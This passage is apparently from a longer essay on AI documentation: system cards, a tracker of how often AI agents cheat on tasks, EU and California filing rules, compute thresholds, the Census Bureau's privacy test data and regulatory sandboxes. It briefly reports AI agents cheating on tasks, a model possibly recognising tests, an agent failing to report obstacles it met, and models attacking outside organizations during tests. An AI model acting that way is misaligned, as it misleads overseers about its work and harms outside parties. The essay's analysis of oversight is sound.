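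By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, an article in Digital Market Reports, he called OpenAI's culture "broken." The company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he was in a good position to compare what the company knew with what it published, but it isn't evidence that any particular card was false. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model supports its reply, but a company can stop one model and still have a poor safety culture. Current employees are best placed to judge between the two accounts, but they may not feel free to talk.

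A government has more power to intervene, but it may do so without using the card. According to Bike4Mind's archive page, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the date on their card, because of a US export-control directive. The card stayed online.

### Tests by other people

Once a model is public, outsiders no longer need an invitation to test it. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios:

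| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker can compare rival models on the same test, which the companies' cards do badly. In its results, one of Google's models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

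The result gives OpenAI some support for the claim that its new model behaves well as an agent. Gray Swan is not entirely independent of the company, because it also collaborated on tests for the GPT-6 Astra card. A bigger problem is that a model good at recognizing tests might also recognize Gray Swan's. A low rate of cheating also would not rule out the fault OpenAI itself reported, since an agent could do a task honestly and still fail to mention an obstacle it met.

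A buyer should ask what a test measures before treating it as confirmation of a system card's claims. If a company wants an agent to process insurance claims, it might test the agent on old claims with missing documents and check whether its reports mention the missing documents. The company could do this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and the result would be more useful than another general score.

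Outside testing is becoming more difficult, however. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A tracker of public models can't cover a model that a company has shelved, so nobody can use Gray Swan's scenarios to find out how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

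## Documents filed with regulators in the EU and California

Companies began publishing system cards by choice, but the law now requires some of what they contain. California's SB 53 requires the developer of a new frontier model to publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, by the model's release date. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to keep documentation that officials can demand to see.

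A company that must file a document with a regulator can't leave out a required subject because it is awkward. If the company refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer, the regulator may fine it. But officials may have to keep what they read confidential, so the public may learn less from a required document than from one a company chose to publish.

### The EU's form

The AI Act's documentation rules cover general-purpose models, which other companies often build into their own products. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which contains the EU's list of risks, also has a transparency chapter with a form that companies can fill in to meet the Act's documentation requirements. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still provide the information. Developers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless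 the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk."

The form, which also exists separately as the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, has three columns of checkboxes showing who may see each item. One column is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Another is for national authorities, which mostly supervise products built on those models, and the third is for the "downstream" companies that make the products.

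| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | No |
| Steps taken to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

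Downstream companies should get the items meant for them without asking. Officials have to request theirs, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need. So in most cases the developer doesn't file the form but keeps it in case officials ask.

For example, the row on bias could cause problems for a software company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. The company may be held responsible for unequal results, but the form doesn't entitle it to the developer's account of how the developer looked for bias in the data. The company can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The developer then normally has 14 days to reply, though it can still protect its trade secrets.

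A bigger gap is that the form has no field for test results, such as the table of error rates by group that a model card should have. An official could read the whole form and not find out how often the model fails. The form does have a field for describing measures against bias, with a recommended length of 200 words.

The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, argues that transparency rules should cover the parts of AI development that matter most in the real world, many of which concern data. The form covers data in some detail, but much of that detail goes only to officials, and the code merely encourages companies to consider publishing it. The Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

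Changes to system cards can be hard to trace. The form helps with this because companies that sign the code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an official can find out what has changed.

### The confidential safety report

Developers of models with systemic risk have to provide much more documentation. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they write a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model, which contains much of the same information as a system card.

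The report must also include information that system cards often lack. When Mowshowitz read Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2, he wanted to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion about biological weapons. The code comes close to requiring an answer, because a company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold." It must also explain how it decided to proceed, whether outside evaluators influenced that decision, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

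Companies also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that an engineer at the AI Office can see what the company counted as a safe answer. But if a model gives a dangerous answer 2 percent of the time, five random samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The office would need about 150 samples for a 95 percent chance. It can request more samples, but this depends on someone there realizing that they are needed.

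The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company normally has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company doesn't need the office's approval before a release.

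A company must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A near miss can count, even if it involved a similar model. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of what changed and why.

### What California requires

SB 53 relies more on publication. A "large frontier developer," meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework covers matters such as the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model weights. The company must follow its framework. It can change its limits even when a model is close to reaching them, but if the change is material, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons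 within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The basic report is short and covers things like intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, like the incident reports that go to the same office.

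| Document | Who owes it | Who can read it | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Developers of general-purpose models, though they may use another format | Officials on request; downstream companies see part of it | Items not marked for that reader |
| EU safety and security report | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office | Only what national security law protects |
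| California framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones owe more | Anyone | The same |
| California summaries on internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Details, since the company writes the summary |

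In California, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full text for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing, as they did with METR's review of Anthropic.

The EU's AI Office can see far more than California's officials, but the public can read more of what California requires from companies. The Californian documents would therefore be more useful to a journalist who wants to compare a company's promises with its conduct. An engineer who wants to check a test result would benefit more from the AI Office's access.

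The penalties also differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the EU's maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### The number that decides who files

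Both laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide who owes these documents. Engineers measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. They can estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more per parameter.

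Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Threshold | What it decides | The Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Whether the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose | Far above |
| 10^25 FLOP | Whether the AI Act presumes systemic risk | 3.8 times the threshold |
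| 10^26 FLOP | Whether SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model | 38 percent of the threshold |

The lowest threshold comes from guidelines that are not binding (Clifford Chance, 2025). The guidelines also include a criterion based on what the model can produce, such as language. The other two thresholds are in the laws themselves.

The Llama model is therefore subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to California's. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU duties aren't urgent, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

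A compute threshold is an example of what Star and Griesemer called coincident boundaries. Collectors and biologists at Berkeley used the same outline of California but filled it with different things. An engineer and a lawyer can likewise agree on which models are above 10^25 FLOP but care about different properties of those models. An engineer uses a figure like 3.8 × 10^25 as a rough measure of scale that helps predict what a model can do and what it cost, so it makes little difference whether the true figure is 3.6 or 4.0. The figure also determines the model's legal status, so the difference between 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25 could matter a great deal to a lawyer.

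The lawyer could also multiply correctly but use the wrong parameter count, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a company advertises a model with a trillion parameters that uses only 100 billion for each token, and trains it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying by a trillion gives 9.4 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold. The correct figure is 100 billion, which gives 9.4 × 10^24, slightly below the threshold. The formula also covers only one training run, and later training adds to the total. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

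An outsider can make this estimate only if the developer publishes both numbers, as Meta did. The AI Office can ask for the actual figure. But a national authority that received only the order of magnitude, 10^25, could not tell whether a model was barely over the EU threshold or close to California's.

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that computation is a poor measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing, since smaller models often overtake larger ones as methods improve. A developer can also make a small model more capable without adding much computation to its training run, by training it on a large model's answers or letting it use more computation on each answer after release.

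Defenders of the thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, see them as a first filter. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. I find this convincing for large models, since the threshold only determines who has to do the proper tests.

The case for a threshold is weaker for small but dangerous models, because they would fall below it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it does not. California's definition allows neither, although a state agency will recommend updates each year from 2027.

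### What had been enforced by December 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, with formal powers in reserve. A company that refuses a request for information can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

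Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

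Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which models attacked outside organizations during tests. According to a summary of that report by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

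The office may not be able to do much with the answers. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article think this exemption covers the incidents. SB 53 is clearer about a company's internal use of its own models, because its frameworks and confidential summaries must cover the risks from that use.

No fine seems to have followed in the EU by early December. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step could each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years. The process may therefore be slow. Under the draft, companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

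The Act's separate documentation rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new start dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

There is much less public evidence of enforcement in California, where the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December.

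### Whether companies comply only on paper

A company could produce all these documents without changing how it builds or releases a model. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work. For example, a company might set up a safety committee because respectable companies have one, but still let the product team decide everything.

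Lauren Edelman found that vague laws encourage this. US civil-rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped, but judges came to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped define what compliance meant. Scholars call this symbolic compliance.

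Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, because the systems are easier to audit.

Power's argument applies well to the EU's documentation form. A developer can accurately describe its bias-detection methods in 200 words even if those methods failed. The argument applies less well to the safety report, because the company has to submit actual outputs from its tests and the AI Office can ask for more.

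Edelman's argument depends on how much officials defer to the paperwork. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company that follows the code complies with the Act, but according to the code itself, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents insufficient even though both companies had signed the code. This is the best evidence so far that officials are not simply accepting what they receive, but it comes from a single news report and doesn't show that either company changed anything.

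SB 53 may be more open to the problem Edelman described, because each company writes much of the rule it must follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior because the company had rated the model High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

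I can't say who was right, but the dispute shows that an outsider can now cite a sentence in a company's framework and accuse the company of breaking the law. Before SB 53, a company that departed from its framework risked only embarrassment. Unfortunately, the legal duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer, much as fear of liability may keep specific harms out of model cards.

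Even perfect legal compliance may fall short of what people want from these companies. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (*Stronger Together*, 2023) distinguish ethical, legal and technical meanings of compliance. For example, training a model on artists' images without their consent might be legal in the United States, but many artists would still consider it wrong. They also warn that organizations may choose ethical principles for convenience or just for "ticking the boxes."

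But the same paper gives a reason to value technical paperwork. Whether a language model violates someone's privacy depends partly on how likely it is to memorize particular documents. A lawyer can't work out that likelihood from the statute, so an engineer has to measure and record it.

A more general reply to the theory is that routine paperwork builds skills on both sides. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) developed documentation templates for the AI Act with feedback from engineers, managers and specialists in technology law. They deliberately mixed legal and technical language and added definitions so that auditors and regulators could follow the most technical parts. Each team fills in the parts it knows about. For instance, the people who handle the data describe where it came from, and those who build the application describe its limits.

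*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) identifies practical questions a company would have to settle before filling in such documents for a high-risk system. The company may need confidential details from the supplier of a model or dataset, and it has to decide which changes are big enough to require an update. A company that has never asked its supplier for such details would probably learn something from having to ask. The paper proposes a short summary card that leaves out sensitive information, so that people without technical training can discuss the system.

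Regulators learn too. The AI Office spent a year in technical discussions with developers before it could fine anyone, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. That experience may be why it could tell that the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic were inadequate. Some of its staff may be acquiring what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

But there is little direct evidence for this reply. The templates show that engineers and lawyers can produce a document together, but they don't show that the resulting products are safer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months of enforcement will shape whether companies take the code seriously or treat it as a "voluntary gesture," and those months have only just passed.

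METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework, written for an imaginary developer, that draws on both the EU code and SB 53. A company new to these rules could use it to learn what it should be doing, or could copy the text and replace the developer's name with its own.

An official who suspected copying could pick one paragraph and ask for the test records behind it. The EU's AI Office has the power to request those records. California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of internal risks, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the records.

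Employees may notice before any official does that a company's practices differ from its filings. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

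## The US Census Bureau's test data for its privacy algorithm

The US Census Bureau let outsiders test a technical choice before committing to it, whereas the documents that AI companies file with regulators mostly describe choices the companies have already made. The bureau planned to protect people's privacy in the 2020 census by adding random errors to the published figures. Between 2019 and 2021, it ran successive versions of its algorithm on the 2010 census and published the results, so that people who relied on census data could see how the errors would affect their work.

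### Noise and the privacy budget

The Bureau has to publish detailed figures about small areas without revealing anyone's answers. This is hard because readers can combine tables. If one table shows that a block has only one 71-year-old woman, and another breaks down the block's residents by age and race, anyone can work out her race.

Bureau staff simulated an attack of this kind on some of their own published tables and rebuilt individual records for the whole country. According to the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023), 91.8 percent of the rebuilt records exactly matched the confidential ones on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The rebuilt records had no names, but an attacker might find names by comparing the records with a voter list or a commercial database.

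In earlier censuses, the Bureau protected privacy mainly by swapping some records between areas. It kept the details secret because anyone who knew them might be able to reverse the swaps.

Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, adds random noise to the counts instead. It guarantees that if two versions of the census differ only in that one leaves out a single person, no published result is more than e^ε times as likely under one version as under the other, where e is about 2.718. The Bureau calls ε (epsilon) the "privacy-loss budget." At ε = 0 the results would reveal nothing about anyone but would be useless. At ε = 1 a result could be up to 2.7 times as likely with the person included, and at ε = 4 up to 55 times.

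Every published statistic uses up part of the budget. Suppose the Bureau divided a budget of 4 equally among 40 counts that all include the same person, so each count got 0.1. In the simplest version of the method, the typical error in a count is about 1 divided by its share of the budget, or 10 people here. An error of that size hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but it would ruin the figures for a block of 30. With a budget of 20, the typical error would be 2 people.

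A larger ε makes the figures more accurate but protects people's privacy less. Choosing ε is a policy decision, since the mathematics doesn't determine how large it should be.

### Six releases

The Bureau first published the source code of an early version of the algorithm, which ran to 62,572 lines of Python, according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). Few demographers could have learned from the code how the algorithm would change their county's figures. In October 2019 the Bureau released the first demonstration data based on the 2010 census. The original 2010 tables were already public, so users could compare the two.

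The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gives the budget for that first release, and the Bureau's later documents give the rest:

| Release | ε for data on people | ε for data on housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| May 2020 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| September 2020, corrected in November | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, comparison version | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
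| April 2021, proposed version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| June 2021, final settings | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau held the privacy-loss budget for data on people at 4.0 until 2021 so that it could isolate the effect of improvements to the algorithm. It explained in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) that it had deliberately tuned the early releases for privacy and expected the final budget to be much higher. This was sensible experimental design, but for more than a year outsiders were judging noisier data than any the Bureau intended to publish, which may have hardened the opposition. The Bureau handled this better in April 2021, when it released data from the same algorithm at two budgets.

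The Bureau also reported that the noise in the proposed version changed a county's population by about 5 people on average, compared with an uncertainty of about 960 from ordinary census mistakes. The noise was therefore trivial for counties, but not for blocks, the smallest areas in the census, where the figures were 3 and 6.

Users had about four weeks to respond. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final settings and listed what it had changed because of their comments. For instance, it had allocated more of the budget to race and ethnicity and adjusted the algorithm to make the counts for towns and tribal areas more accurate. It refused a request for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks because that would have left too little privacy protection.

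A budget of 17.14 allows a factor of about 28 million, compared with 55 for a budget of 4, so the formal guarantee alone no longer limits much. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says that the protection people actually get at such high values is harder to know. The simulated attack provides some evidence about it. When Bureau staff repeated the attack on demonstration data from March 2022, which used the final redistricting budget plus more for extra tables, the share of exact matches fell from 91.8 to 33.1 percent.

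### What users found

At a workshop in December 2019, many users presented tests of the first release. They had found substantial errors for small population groups and for places such as towns that don't fit neatly into the Bureau's hierarchy of states, counties and blocks.

One cause was how the algorithm handled negative counts after adding random noise. Noise can push a small count below zero, and the Bureau did not want to publish negative populations. Suppose the algorithm adds 3 to the counts of five empty blocks and subtracts 3 from the counts of five others. The errors cancel out, but once the algorithm raises the negative counts to zero, the ten blocks appear to have 15 residents. The state's total has to stay exact, so the algorithm must subtract those 15 people from other places. As a result, small populations tended to come out too large and some bigger ones too small. The Bureau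 later acknowledged that the workshop had exposed "unacceptable and problematic data biases and distortions," and it changed the design.

The people affected would probably not have learned this from a written description. The Bureau could have truthfully told a mayor that the noise averaged zero, and the mayor would have reasonably concluded that the published figures were not biased. The demonstration data also let people investigate questions about their own work. Tennessee, for example, shares part of its sales tax among its towns by population, at about $115 per resident. Comparing the two versions of the 2010 data shows that about 5 percent of American towns with 500 or fewer people had errors of at least 5 percent. If noise lowered a Tennessee town's count by 25 people, the town would lose about $2,900.

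Users judged the data differently depending on the areas they studied. Two analysts found a later release good enough for studying the ages of people in New York City's neighborhoods, which average about 40,000 residents. A planning commission in northern Virginia divides its region into 1,415 small zones to plan roads and fire stations, and it judged the household-size data unusable for the 503 zones with fewer than 450 people. In 2022, after the Bureau had raised the budget, the rural demographer Mueller found errors of 10 percent or more for Black, Hispanic and Native American populations in many very rural counties.

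Redistricting experts and civil-rights groups used the data too. Kenny and colleagues, who were among the redistricting experts, suggested that there might be no value of ε that protected privacy well enough and kept the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Ochoa and Minnis, working for two civil-rights organizations, examined the algorithm's effects on Latino and Asian American communities, and were among those who thought the Bureau was still not open enough. Users also told the Bureau that errors differed between racially mixed areas and more uniform ones, and it adjusted the algorithm in response.

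All these comparisons had a flaw, acknowledged in the 2019 memorandum. The published 2010 tables also contained deliberate errors, from swapping, and the Bureau could not say how many. This did not affect comparisons of each block's total population or number of adults, which the 2010 method had left unchanged. But if a block's racial makeup differed between the two versions, an outsider could not tell how much of the difference came from the new noise and how much from the old swaps.

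An AI company could offer a similar test of a chatbot's safety filter. It might run 1,000 of a clinic's past patient questions, with the names removed, through the chatbot at two filter settings and give the clinic both sets of answers. A nurse could then count the dangerous answers the filter let through and the ordinary questions it blocked, without needing to know how the filter works.

### "Beware objects without experts"

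Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, analyze the episode using the ideas of the boundary object and the "handoff." Deirdre Mulligan, a co-author of the paper, developed the handoff model with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The model is a way to examine what else changes, such as who makes decisions and whose knowledge counts, when one component replaces another that seems to do the same job. For example, when phone makers added fingerprint readers alongside passcodes, they also changed what users and developers were each responsible for.

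The Bureau had to keep answers confidential before and after it adopted differential privacy. Under the old method, statisticians made many separate judgments about which records to swap. Differential privacy condensed many of these judgments into a few settings, which theoretical computer scientists understood best. It also removed the need to keep the method secret, so the Bureau could publish its code and invite comments.

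The Bureau created many potential boundary objects, including the demonstration data, interactive notebooks, videos and a handbook. Abdu and colleagues think these were only partly successful. In a lesson titled "Beware objects without experts," they say each community needs someone it trusts who understands the object well enough to explain it and argue over it. They extend this warning to the documents that AI researchers have promoted for transparency, including model cards.

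The study uses public documents, not interviews, and doesn't evaluate which objects worked, so it can't show that a trusted expert would have changed any group's mind. But the demographers' experience fits the lesson. The Bureau released the demonstration data as raw files, and in *Latest Privacy-Protected Demonstration Data and Metrics* (2020) it thanks IPUMS NHGIS, a historical data project, for volunteering to convert them into usable tables. Demographers then had the data in a familiar format from people they already knew.

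Tribal leaders had a harder time following the discussion. In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians complained that the Bureau's consultations were not meaningful because the Bureau had pitched them "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience." The data for tribal areas did become more accurate after users reported problems, which suggests that a few analysts could improve the data even when most of the people affected couldn't follow the discussion. But the leaders still had to trust those analysts. Someone with interactional expertise in computer science who already worked for the tribes might have helped. An advisory committee also pointed out that many people with a stake in the census lacked the time or energy to take part, or didn't know that they could.

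The Bureau's openness also led some users to trust its older data less. Many had treated earlier census tables as exact, and learned only then that the Bureau had been altering them for decades. Organizers who encouraged people to answer the census wondered why they should bother if the results would be so noisy.

### What was never open

The demonstration data drew attention to ε, and users persuaded the Bureau to change it substantially, but they had much less influence over other choices. The Bureau had decided on its own that the confidentiality law required this kind of protection, and it never opened that interpretation to discussion. Two speakers at the 2019 workshop objected that the number of people in a town "has never been assumed private." Changing ε could not have fully resolved this objection, because it was about what the Bureau was protecting.

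The Bureau also decided which counts would stay exact. In 2010 it kept the population of every block exact, but for 2020 it did so only for states and larger areas. It rejected a request from the National Congress of American Indians to keep state-level figures for tribal areas exact.

In 2021, more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked the Bureau for its "noisy measurement files," which contain the counts after the algorithm adds noise but before it removes negative numbers. The files would have let them measure how much error each step caused. The Bureau initially refused, partly because it feared that a second set of figures would confuse the public. It released the files for the 2010 demonstration data in April 2023, long after states had received their redistricting data.

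### The ban on noise

When the Bureau chose the final settings, its acting director, Ron Jarmin, called them "the best balance" between usable statistics and privacy, and credited "candid feedback" from users. The National Academies' panel was more critical in *Assessing the 2020 Census*. It supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the new system had delayed the data, reduced how much the Bureau published and made some of it worse. For example, tables that combined facts about households and their members were available down to the block level in 2010, but only down to the state level in 2020. The panel thought differential privacy might still be the best approach, but wrote that "the case for it has not been made."

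On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Bureau to make its figures less detailed instead, for example by rounding them or combining areas, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment.

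A department spokesperson argued that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects the ban to remove so much detail that most political mapmakers will find the 2030 redistricting data unusable. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organizations of researchers and data users predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials have since conceded that they will have to stop publishing some data.

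Users had spent nearly two years persuading the Bureau to adjust a setting. Five years later, its parent department abolished the setting by order, without consulting them. The Bureau now describes the order as a "positive shift." In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau promises to release new demonstration data in mid-2027 so that users can comment on its plans for the 2030 census. Users will be able to test how much detail they can do without, but they won't be able to test whether they would prefer some noise.

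## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company and a public authority examine a product together, usually before the company puts it on the market. People who relied on census data, by contrast, tested the Census Bureau's algorithm on their own and sent in comments. Sandboxes date from 2016, when British financial regulators began letting firms try out new technology under supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology.

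### What the EU AI Act provides

Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act set out how regulatory sandboxes for AI work. Under *Article 58*, a national authority should decide on a company's application within three months, and small firms normally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree on a "sandbox plan," which sets the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. The company can develop, train and test its system for a limited period while the authority supervises and advises, and the plan may include tests in real-world conditions. Participation is voluntary, and *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that sandboxes aren't only for high-risk systems.

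At the end, the authority issues an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can later use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

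The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 only one of the EU's 27 member states had a sandbox in operation. This was presumably Spain, which opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and that December published guidelines based on the experience. Others may have opened since May. The Act originally required every country to set up or join a sandbox by August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July extended the deadline to August 2, 2027. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox.

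### The dog exhibition

When a company and an authority enter a sandbox, they have to start working together before they have agreed on how to do it. Charlotte Lee, who studies collaborative work, watched a museum team in a similar position. Between December 2001 and March 2003 she spent more than 200 hours with curators, educators, designers and builders who were creating a traveling exhibition about wild and domestic dogs.

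The curators wrote a long text that covered every topic and suggested what the displays might look like. They considered it the plan for the exhibition. The educators treated it as raw material because they believed that even a diligent visitor would stay only about 20 minutes. They wrote a much shorter version, which soon replaced the curators' text as everyone's working document. One curator was stunned to discover that the staff seemed to be removing whole concepts.

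An exhibit designer whom Lee calls Martin sketched a small theater that would display objects and tell myths about dogs. The educators liked the idea but were already behind schedule, so they discouraged him from showing the sketch to the curators. At the next meeting, the curators complained again that the exhibition had too little about culture. Martin showed them his sketch, and they persuaded the rest of the team to accept the theater.

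Some documents caused less trouble. For instance, another designer made a table to show the graphic artists which pictures belonged with which labels. She had to invent the headings as she went and then explain to the artists how to read them.

*Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (Lee, 2007) applies its title phrase to working documents like these, which people use to settle what they are making, who does which part and whose plan counts. A boundary object, by contrast, presupposes that the groups have largely settled these questions. A collector at Berkeley could fill in a field notebook without discussion because Grinnell had already decided what went in it. The museum team had no such decision to work from. The curators tried to supply one with their long text, but the educators didn't accept it.

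Lee thought that researchers had turned "boundary object" into a catch-all for anything that passes between groups, and Star herself made a version of this complaint three years later. One of Lee's examples is a study of a semiconductor equipment manufacturer where the assemblers couldn't follow the engineers' drawings until somebody explained them. The study treated the drawings as boundary objects, although by definition a boundary object meets the information needs of every group that uses it.

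Lee traced part of the problem to the "managerial bias" that Star and Griesemer had admitted, which led them to say little about any arguments over the standard methods. Later readers got the impression that boundary objects pass smoothly from one group to the next. Lee suggested that negotiating artifacts may be an early stage of boundary objects, but she had studied only one team and left the question open.

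### The system and the law

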